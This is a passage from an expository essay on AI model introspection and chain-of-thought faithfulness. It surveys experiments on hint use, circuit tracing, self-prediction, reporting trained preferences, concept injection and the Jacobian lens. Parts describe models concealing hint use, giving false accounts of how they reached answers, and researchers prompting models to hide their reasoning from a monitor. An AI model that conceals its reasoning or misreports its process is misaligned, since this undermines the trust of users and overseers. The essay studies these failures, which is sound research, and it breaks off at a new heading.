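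The 90 per cent figure can mislead, because a model could come close to it while rarely mentioning the hint. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its runs on every question, at least one of 16 runs would mention it 89 per cent of the time. A user, who normally gets only one chain of thought, would then see no mention of the hint about seven times in eight. Lack of space is also a less likely explanation for the omissions, because Chen found that chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

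Their judge was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the chains of thought it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31 per cent of the real mentions. They repeated the tests on chains of thought that did not contain even the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### Hints that take work to follow

A model can use a clue like "The answer is D" without writing anything down, because the clue takes no working out. METR tested what happens when a clue does need working out. Its researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One, disguised as a programmer's note, gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. They attached the clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and whose whole-number answers would be hard to guess. If the model solved a problem with a clue attached, it had almost certainly used the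 clue.

METR also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 to solve each clue immediately, with no chain of thought. A model almost always failed to solve some of the clues this way. METR examined 21,272 runs with such clues and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it had worked out the clue nor said that it was using one.

Either of those was enough to pass. In an example METR invented, a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, as the clue required. This passes because the steps are there, even though the model gives a false account of where they came from. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they often failed, even on hard clues. The looser standard suits an overseer who wants to catch the calculation, but not a user who wants to know the source of the answer.

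METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked it to decide whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those without. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, which models often failed to mention. An answer that appears without a proper solution is suspicious even if the chain of thought doesn't say where it came from. But the task may have been easier than it would be in practice, because the runs with and without clues used different prompts and problems of different difficulty.

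Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically ignored the clues, so METR had to firmly instruct the models to use them, which may have made the models mention the clues more. The thousands of runs also used only about a hundred clues, many of them similar. On the other hand, specialists spent 119 hours writing prompts to make the models hide what they were doing, but succeeded only with easy clues.

Dhoot and colleagues did not tell their models to use the hints. One of their harder hints gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, counting A as 0. X is then 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which means option C. The rate at which most models followed such hints without showing the calculation fell close to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed them often, but almost always showed its working. The experiment doesn't show whether the other models were unable to work out the hint without writing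 it out or were less likely to follow it once they had.

The line between easy and hard hints also differs between models. Most of the 11 models needed a chain of thought to multiply two long numbers and find the remainder after dividing by 4, even though only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder. Opus 4.8 could evidently do this silently, since writing out the steps improved its accuracy by at most 12 percentage points.

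METR expects chains of thought to reveal complicated plans much better than they reveal simple biases. A model doesn't need to calculate anything to take gender into account when it reads a job application, so its chain of thought may give no sign of the bias.

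## Asking a model how it added two numbers or what it prefers

A two-digit sum is also simple enough for a language model to do without writing out any steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

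Together these let the model get the right answer without carrying, because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model for the sum in a chat and told it to answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced how the model had produced 95 in the chat and found the same two routes as before.

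Anyone who went to school could have given that explanation without knowing anything about the model, so it is not evidence of privileged access. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but that those explanations did not determine the method it developed for adding.

Barez and colleagues call this explanation incomplete, "lossy, not false", which seems generous. The remark about 6 + 9 roughly fits the last-digit route, but the model also reported carrying a 1, and nothing in the traced calculation corresponds to that.

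### What the tracing can establish

A single unit in a model's network usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable model, with 30 million "features", to imitate much of the original's internal work. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. To learn what the addition features stood for, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. They then drew a graph of how the features affected each other on a particular prompt.

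The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change a feature inside the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In one test, the model had to supply the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It could do this by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

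That is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit feature, even well beyond arithmetic exercises. It doesn't show that the graph is complete, because the imitation is imperfect and copies the original's way of moving information between tokens without explaining it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needs a few hours to understand each one.

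A carrying step could have taken place in a part of the computation that the tracing missed. But the two routes already account for the answer, so such a step would have contributed little to it.

### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

One false report of how a model added two numbers does not show that models never have privileged access. Researchers can test for it by comparing a model's self-reports with an outsider's guesses, as Nisbett and Bellows did for people who judged the job applicant's file. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues gave the outsider much more help than Nisbett and Bellows did.

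Researchers asked models about answers the models had not yet given. For example, they might ask a model what the second letter of its continuation would be if it had to continue the words "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the right reply is "u". The researchers did not allow a chain of thought, so the model couldn't write the continuation down first.

Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common reply. The researchers then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

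| Model being predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain why it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, so more examples would probably not have helped.

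In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that could predict its own answers and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

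This is fairly good evidence that the trained models used information that the outsiders lacked, but the models may have used it in a very limited way. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might internally produce the answer it would give and then pick out that answer's second letter, a process they call self-simulation. Similarly, a person can imagine being offered tea and notice how they would answer, without learning why they like tea.

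Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on longer outputs. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked how long a reply would be or what they would name the main character of a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a model will abandon its answer when a user says "Are you sure?", which developers might want to know. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

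### The outsider as a near twin

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, which weakens the comparison. Two models trained on different data will predict each other poorly even if neither has special access to itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) wanted to compare a model with others nearly identical to it. Their 21 models included some that differed only in the random seed used for training.

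They asked about grammar, where researchers can measure what a model has learned without asking it. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so its preference between "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps" is

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

A positive result means the model gives the first sentence the higher probability. Song and colleagues asked the model which sentence was better English and compared its answer with this result. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

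The models mostly chose the grammatical sentence, whether judged by their answers or by their probabilities, so they had understood the question. But the correlation between a model's answers and the strength of its measured preference never exceeded 0.25. Once the researchers controlled for how similar two models were, a model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than another model's. They got the same result when they asked which of two words was a better continuation, even for strings of random words with no right answer.

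This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because their models also did poorly until they had special training. But it shows that an outsider's failure is weak evidence of introspection unless the outsider closely resembles the model. The experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed is less open to this objection, because it compared the model's predictions with its own old and new answers.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) did find that newer models, without special training, predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021) on tasks such as naming a particular word of a reply in advance. But the other models came from different companies or were different versions from the same company, and they had no training on the behaviour they had to predict. A nearly identical model might have predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself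 did.

In one experiment, researchers sorted a model's activations for various sentences into two groups, and the model learned from examples to say which group a new sentence belonged to. This looked like knowledge of its own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) later gave the task to a simple classifier that received only the input words, before any layer had processed them, and it did at least as well. When they redefined the groups so that these no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

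Singh and colleagues add that privileged access would not be enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model that labels a film review as positive has to use its activations to do so, but the label is not a report about those activations. They want evidence that a model represents its own states as states, which self-simulation would not provide.

### Preferences that researchers chose at random

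A model that can predict its answer may still be unable to give the reason for it. Psychologists compare the weights people say they give to different factors with weights fitted to their decisions, but they have to work with the preferences people already have. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented preferences and trained models to act on them.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between two flats at a time. The flats differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and Macbeth had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights.

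The character always chose the option with the higher score, or utility. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, who built on this experiment, write the score as

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight for attribute i, xᵢ is the option's value for that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the attribute's range. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Σ adds up the five results.

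Suppose Macbeth is choosing between two flats that differ only in floor area and ceiling height. Its weights are −50 for floor area (50 to 150 square metres) and 100 for ceiling height (2 to 4 metres), with each range scaled from 0 to 1. A flat of 130 square metres with 3-metre ceilings scores (−50 × 0.8) + (100 × 0.5) = 10. A flat of 70 square metres with 2.5-metre ceilings scores (−50 × 0.2) + (100 × 0.25) = 15. Macbeth chooses the smaller flat with the lower ceilings, which few people would have guessed.

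After training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models new choices and used regression to estimate how heavily each model weighted each attribute. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute and compared its answers with the estimated weights.

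| Source of the reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' answers show that common sense is almost no help in guessing the weights. The trained models could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices either, because no conversation contained both the choices and the reports. Something they had learned from making choices must have affected their reports. Still, a correlation of 0.54 is only moderate, since the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights.

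To give the models practice at reporting, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. Practice also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not chosen, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This improvement is harder to interpret because a model's ordinary ideas about what a character would like come partly from common sense, so an outsider might also guess those weights quite well.

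Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation found in people is about 0.80. They don't claim that their models introspected. Training on the choices may have taught the models to describe the preferences as a side effect, just as a child made to share may learn both to share and to call herself generous, without basing that description on her sharing. Singh and colleagues also point out that the reports could come from stored knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. The models were also reporting what they would weigh as Macbeth, which may be closer to knowing a fact about a character than to knowing themselves.

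### Looking inside for grounding

Atkinson and colleagues investigated where such reports come from. They call a report "faithful" if it matches the model's behaviour, which is what "accurate" means here. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate and grounded.

The researchers used Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. They trained an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. All five model sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, began to report its new preferences accurately. After training, two of the smaller models tended to report the opposite of their actual preferences, which the researchers could not fully explain.

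Even the largest model learned to choose long before it learned to report. The researchers saved copies, called checkpoints, as they trained a tuned version of it:

| Checkpoint | Correlation of its choices with the intended weights | Correlation of its reports with the weights it used |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between these checkpoints, nobody trained the model to report anything. A developer who tested only the earlier checkpoint's choices would have seen that the model had largely learned its task, but not that its reports about its preferences were nearly useless.

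The earlier checkpoints reported much better when the researchers let them write a chain of thought first. They may have worked through the options in writing and inferred the weights from that text, which a reader could also have done.

The difference between the checkpoints seems to depend partly on where the adapter stores the preferences. When the researchers removed the adapter from successive layers, the later checkpoint's choices and reports changed five or six layers sooner. They suspect the model already has a mechanism for putting information into words, and that the preferences have to be available before it runs. If so, a preference that becomes available too late can affect a choice but not a report.

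They tested this idea on a 40-layer model whose reports had been inaccurate when they trained all its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers did not, so the improvement wasn't simply due to a smaller adapter.

If a report is grounded, the model should use some of the same parts to make a choice and to describe it. To measure this, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. The models in each pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. Both chose well, but only the model from the late checkpoint reported accurately.

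For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the newly trained adapter contributed to its choices, and then how much it contributed to its reports. This gave two long lists of numbers, d for deciding and r for reporting, which they compared using cosine similarity:

similarity = (d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + …) / (length of d × length of r)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a toy model with three parts, suppose the contributions are 4, 3 and 0 for deciding and 0, 3 and 4 for reporting. Both lists have length 5, so the similarity is 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36. It would be 1 if the two tasks used the parts in the same proportions, and 0 if they shared no parts.

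The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. In the accurate reporters, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both reporting and deciding. In the inaccurate ones, it mattered most at layer 38 for reporting but at layer 49 for deciding. The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

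This tests grounding more directly than comparing reports with behaviour does, and it doesn't require anyone to read the reports. But all the models that reported accurately started from the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the early checkpoint, so the measure might partly reflect how long the starting model had trained. Atkinson and colleagues also looked within the early checkpoint, which reported some characters' preferences much better than others'. The correlation between similarity and accuracy there was only 0.197, with a margin of error that almost included zero.

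The scores also overlapped too much to judge any single model by its score. A model that reports accurately but scores low might be a "correct confabulator", the researchers' term for one whose reports are true but don't come from the preferences they describe. It might equally be a grounded reporter that the measure failed to detect.

The setting is very narrow. Atkinson and colleagues found a similar early-layer pattern in a large Gemma 4 model, but they ran the 32-pair test only on Qwen3. They also studied small adapters and preferences that were set by five numbers in a known formula. A model's reasons for recommending a drug are unlikely to be so simple. Anyone who wanted to rely on the measure there would first need a set of recommendations whose real causes they already knew.

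## Which of its internal states a model can report

Researchers can be sure what caused a model's report if they introduce the cause themselves. Suppose they push a model's activations towards the pattern that appears when it reads about bread, without mentioning bread in the prompt, and ask whether it notices anything unusual. If it says it is thinking about bread, they know the idea came from the pattern they added. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced this test in 2025 and called the method concept injection.

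### Planting a concept

To plant bread, a researcher first needs a list of numbers that stands for it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded the model's activation just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activation for many other words, which removed whatever the prompts had in common:

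v = (activation for "bread") − (average activation for other words)

The result, v, is a concept vector. While the model worked on a new prompt, Lindsey added a multiple of this vector to its activations at one layer:

new activation = old activation + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the injection.

The new prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it made sense, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could pass by writing "bread" for no apparent reason and then inferring from its own text that someone had interfered, which any reader of the text could also do.

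Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models in the study, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, neither model claimed to detect anything in 100 trials.

A yes from such a model is much stronger evidence than a no. Suppose a model reports 20 per cent of injections and never gives a false alarm, and half of its trials contain an injection. A yes then always means there was an injection, but after a no the chance of one is still 44 per cent, down only slightly from 50 per cent. Even if a model gives no false alarms in a hundred trials without injections, that can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3 per cent.

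The model usually didn't report a weak injection, and a very strong one made it ramble about the concept or write gibberish. At strengths in between, it sometimes denied detecting the concept in an answer that the concept had clearly influenced. With the vector for "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

### What counts as introspective awareness

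Lindsey says a model shows introspective awareness of a state only if its description of the state meets four conditions. The description must be accurate and grounded. The state must also influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written, a condition Lindsey calls internality. This excludes the Gemini model that judged its sampling temperature from its own unadventurous replies. Finally, the model must have registered that it is in the state before describing it, which Lindsey calls metacognitive representation.

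The fourth condition is the hardest to test. If someone pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about", as it would for almost any answer, and then write "love" only because of the push. It would have described its state correctly without recognising it. Lindsey therefore started with a yes-or-no question, since a push towards "love" does not in itself make "yes" more likely. He regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the metacognitive representation.

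The injection might have made the model more likely to say yes to anything, so Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model still answered no. A model pushed towards bread might also claim to detect a thought because this gave it an opening to talk about bread. Lindsey therefore used another version of the prompt to tell the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could talk about bread either way. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

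Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense. The model then said the word had been an accident, whereas most of the people holding the wrong photograph did not disown it. But when Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the model's activations from before that point, it accepted the word as intended. The model therefore seems to have used those earlier activations to decide whether it had meant the word.

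Opus 4.1 often added details to its reports, such as calling a planted thought "overly intense". Lindsey could check whether the model had detected and named the planted concept, but not whether anything in the model was intense. He warns that such details may be invented.

### Detecting something without knowing what it is

Only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, so other researchers have repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 to 50 trials without one.

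| Model | Highest rate of reporting an injection | Highest rate of naming the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

These rates leave out incoherent answers, which Lindsey counted as failures, so they don't show that Qwen is better at this than Claude.

When Qwen misidentified the concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected, it answered "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8 per cent). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 per cent. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should have been near misses, such as "flour" for "bread". Instead, they tended to guess common, pleasant, concrete things, whatever the injected concept was.

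Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is odd but not what it is. They think the right answers come from the injection continuing while the model replied, which pushed it to talk about the concept. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the model identified the concept far less often. The model may be like a person woken by a crash in the night, who knows that something woke them but says it was the cat only as a guess, based on what usually makes noise in their house.

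In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald also put the concept word in the conversation, replacing the model's "Ok" with, for example, "Bread". This raised the rate at which Qwen named the right concept by up to 17.7 percentage points, but the rate at which it detected the injection by at most 11.4. Without an injection, the added word never led either model to report one. So the models seem to use any available clues to guess the concept, but to rely on something internal to detect the injection.

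Even the detection rates are probably inflated. At the layer where Qwen reported the most injections, it also agreed, at one injection strength, that it felt as though it had hands (29 per cent of the time) and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16.3 per cent of coherent answers). At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At the better layers, Lederman and Mahowald still found more yes answers when they asked Qwen about its own injections than when they asked any of these other questions, but some of those answers must reflect a general tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

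### How much depends on the prompt

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into a smaller Qwen model only while it processed the opening exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The model could not be reacting to an injection still in progress, or to anything odd in its own words, so any information about the concept had to come from the stored results of processing the earlier tokens.

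At first, an injection barely raised the probability the model gave to "yes", from 0.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model might access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one.

Other results make it doubtful that the document taught the model where to look. When the prompt asked only vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, the model did best with meaningless filler text as long as the document, reaching 84 per cent accuracy where guessing would give 50. Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had retrained it worked about as well as correctly describing the injection. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

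The injection also affected some answers that had nothing to do with introspection. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it moved the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several prompt conditions, it moved these answers more than it moved the answer about the injection. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* compares the two kinds of question and concludes that current open models do not meet its conditions for introspection.

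The smaller Qwen model could apparently identify some concepts. When it was given a numbered list of nine, its second-to-last layers favoured the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time for programming, 89 per cent for death and 86 per cent for truth, but never for cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting "death" makes the model more likely to pick "death" from any list, whether or not it has recognised anything. That may be so, but the vector for cats readily made the model talk about cats, so it is unclear why this bias would produce the right answer for death but not for cats.

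A model may also hold more information about an injection than its answer shows. In the smaller Qwen model, the signal for "yes" was very strong a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar drop in both of their models, in trials where the model answered no. One possible reason is that developers train models to avoid certain kinds of claims. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, observed that introspection and refusal work against each other in many current models. Lindsey found that some Claude versions with less refusal training did better than the ordinary ones, though others gave many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text did no better than chance, so later training seems to provide part of both the ability to detect injections and the reluctance to report them.

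### Whether the model detects an injection or just an oddity

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a particular concept. This also puts the model in an unusual state, but through ordinary text.

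Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did well at telling injections from normal trials. When those were the only two possible answers, both models often labeled the obsession an injection. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt manipulated you" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nobody had interfered.

The first of these results is not very damaging, since "a researcher has put a thought in my mind" is a fair description of being told that one is obsessed with volcanoes. The second is more damaging, because the models had the right answer available. But Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fail to identify the source of a state and still represent the state. A person can have a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it that morning or thought of it themselves.

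A few results would help show which explanation is right. If a model has access to the content of a planted state, its mistakes in naming the concept should be related to that concept, and it should still be able to name the concept after researchers remove the vector. If it detects injections in particular, it should be able to tell them from instructions in the prompt, and its rate of yes answers to questions about hands and cows should stay close to zero.

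A model could pass all of these tests without introspecting in Singh and colleagues' sense, which requires it to represent its own states as states. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. Such a rule could be very reliable without representing the activations as states of the model. To rule this out, researchers would have to find the mechanism behind the reports and show that it is separate from the ordinary use of the concept. For instance, switching off some part of the network might stop a model from reporting that it was thinking about bread, while leaving it just as likely to mention bread in a story.

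In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. The strongest case for introspection comes from the Claude models, which outsiders cannot examine. Shiller argues that researchers with access to such models should now show that these models really differ from open ones. This seems right, particularly since Lindsey tested models from 2025 and earlier, and his results may not hold for the models people use now.

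### The Jacobian lens

Concept injection tests whether a model can report states that researchers created. It doesn't show which ordinary states the model could report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for such states, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lens takes an activation from the middle of the network and estimates which words it makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. To build it, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in an activation at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. They averaged the results over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

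J = average of (change in final activation / change in activation at layer ℓ)

In symbols, this is J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where h is an activation, t is the token where the change occurs, t′ is that token or a later one, and E means the average. J_ℓ is a square table of numbers. Multiplying an activation by it gives a rough forecast of that activation's effect on the final layer. The model's usual last step then turns the forecast into a score for every token:

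lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, W_U is the table the model itself uses to score tokens, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

As a toy example, suppose activations contain only two numbers. On average, raising the first by 1 raises the first number in the final layer by 2 and doesn't change the second final number. Raising the second by 1 raises the first final number by 1 and the second by 3. The forecast for an activation of (1, 2) is then (2 × 1 + 1 × 2, 3 × 2) = (4, 6). If the first final number is the score for "ant" and the second is the score for "spider", the lens ranks "spider" first.

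The averaging is meant to separate what a state means from what the model is using it for. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The activation for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8" here, but over a thousand unrelated prompts it should mostly make the model more likely to say "spider". The average keeps that general tendency and removes most of the effect specific to a question about legs.

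### A small part of the activations does most of the reporting

Each token has its own direction in the model's activations, and only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for its J-space component. This component made up at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations at every layer. Variance measures how much the activations vary, not how much information they contain, so we can't infer that a model can report a tenth of what it represents.

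To test whether this small part controls reports, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", "soccer" ranked high on the lens's list. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

They then split a concept's full activation pattern into its J-space component and the rest, and swapped only one of the two. They did the same with questions that have an unstated middle step, like the spider question, where swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

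| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item reaches the model's top five words | Two-step question: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the concept's J-space component held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row matters because later layers can rebuild a concept in the J-space from information elsewhere. When this rebuilding was blocked, the rest of the activation had almost no effect, although it contained most of the variance.

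Gurnee and colleagues built the lens to find whatever makes a model say a word, so they expected the effect on the model's answers in the first column. The second column is stronger evidence, because the model never says "spider". The states it is ready to put into words also seem to carry the intermediate steps of its silent reasoning. In another example, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

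In its basic form, the lens only has directions for concepts that the model can write as a single token. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in a form the lens doesn't capture.

Many routine tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for the currency used before the euro, it answered "Franc". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

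Line lengths gave a similar result. To continue a passage with the same line width, a model has to track the number of characters in each line. Sonnet 4.5 did this well, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 places in the prompt and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but didn't affect where it broke lines. So the model has the count either way, but the question puts it in a form the model can report. An overseer may therefore get an accurate answer about a state but be wrong to assume that the state was available in that form before the question.

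The lens may also explain some reports that look invented. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought, and began its reply for it with a claim to have detected one, its most likely guess was "elephant". Nobody had planted that thought, but the lens showed "elephant" while the model was still reading the prompt, so the guess may have correctly reported the model's own state even though it was wrong about the injection. Qwen's reports of "apple" don't seem to have the same explanation, because Lederman and Mahowald used a simpler lens on their prompt without an injection and found hardly any sign of "apple".

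### Dehaene and Naccache's reservations

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which comes from a theory of how the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. In this theory, many specialised processes work separately, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared store that all of them can use. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the J-space a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but list several ways in which it differs from the human workspace.

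In people, a faint image either reaches awareness or fades, with little in between. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition and say that nobody has fully demonstrated it in a model. They suggest showing a model an image at increasing contrast to see whether its J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. Anthropic's researchers have since found signs of this. When the evidence is ambiguous, the early layers represent the ambiguity, but the J-space soon settles on one possibility.

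The capacity also looks too large, at about 25 concepts compared with three or four items in human working memory. Later analysis suggested that the 25 words usually express around six distinct ideas. The model did somewhat worse at arithmetic when it also had to hold a concept in mind, though Dehaene and Naccache think it is still unclear whether its limits resemble human ones.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the brain sustains a thought by passing signals round in loops, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction and loops only by writing another token. The J-space also has no units of its own, since the same units carry information that the model can't report. These differences matter more to the question of consciousness than to whether a model can report a state. Because Dehaene and Naccache are proponents of the theory, they have an interest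 in finding a workspace in a machine, so their reservations deserve more weight than their praise.

The J-space is the closest thing researchers have found in a language model to Ericsson and Simon's heeded information. Both are small, hold the intermediate results of step-by-step work, and leave out well-practised routines, such as keeping lines to the same length. The lens also helps with a weakness in the human theory, because researchers can use it to see what is reportable without asking for a report. But it shows which words a model is ready to output, and a model can have the right words for an explanation that is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying a 1 when it had not done so. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has the same gap between how a model works and how it represents its own workings, though they say the evidence is still thin.

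### Turning activations into English

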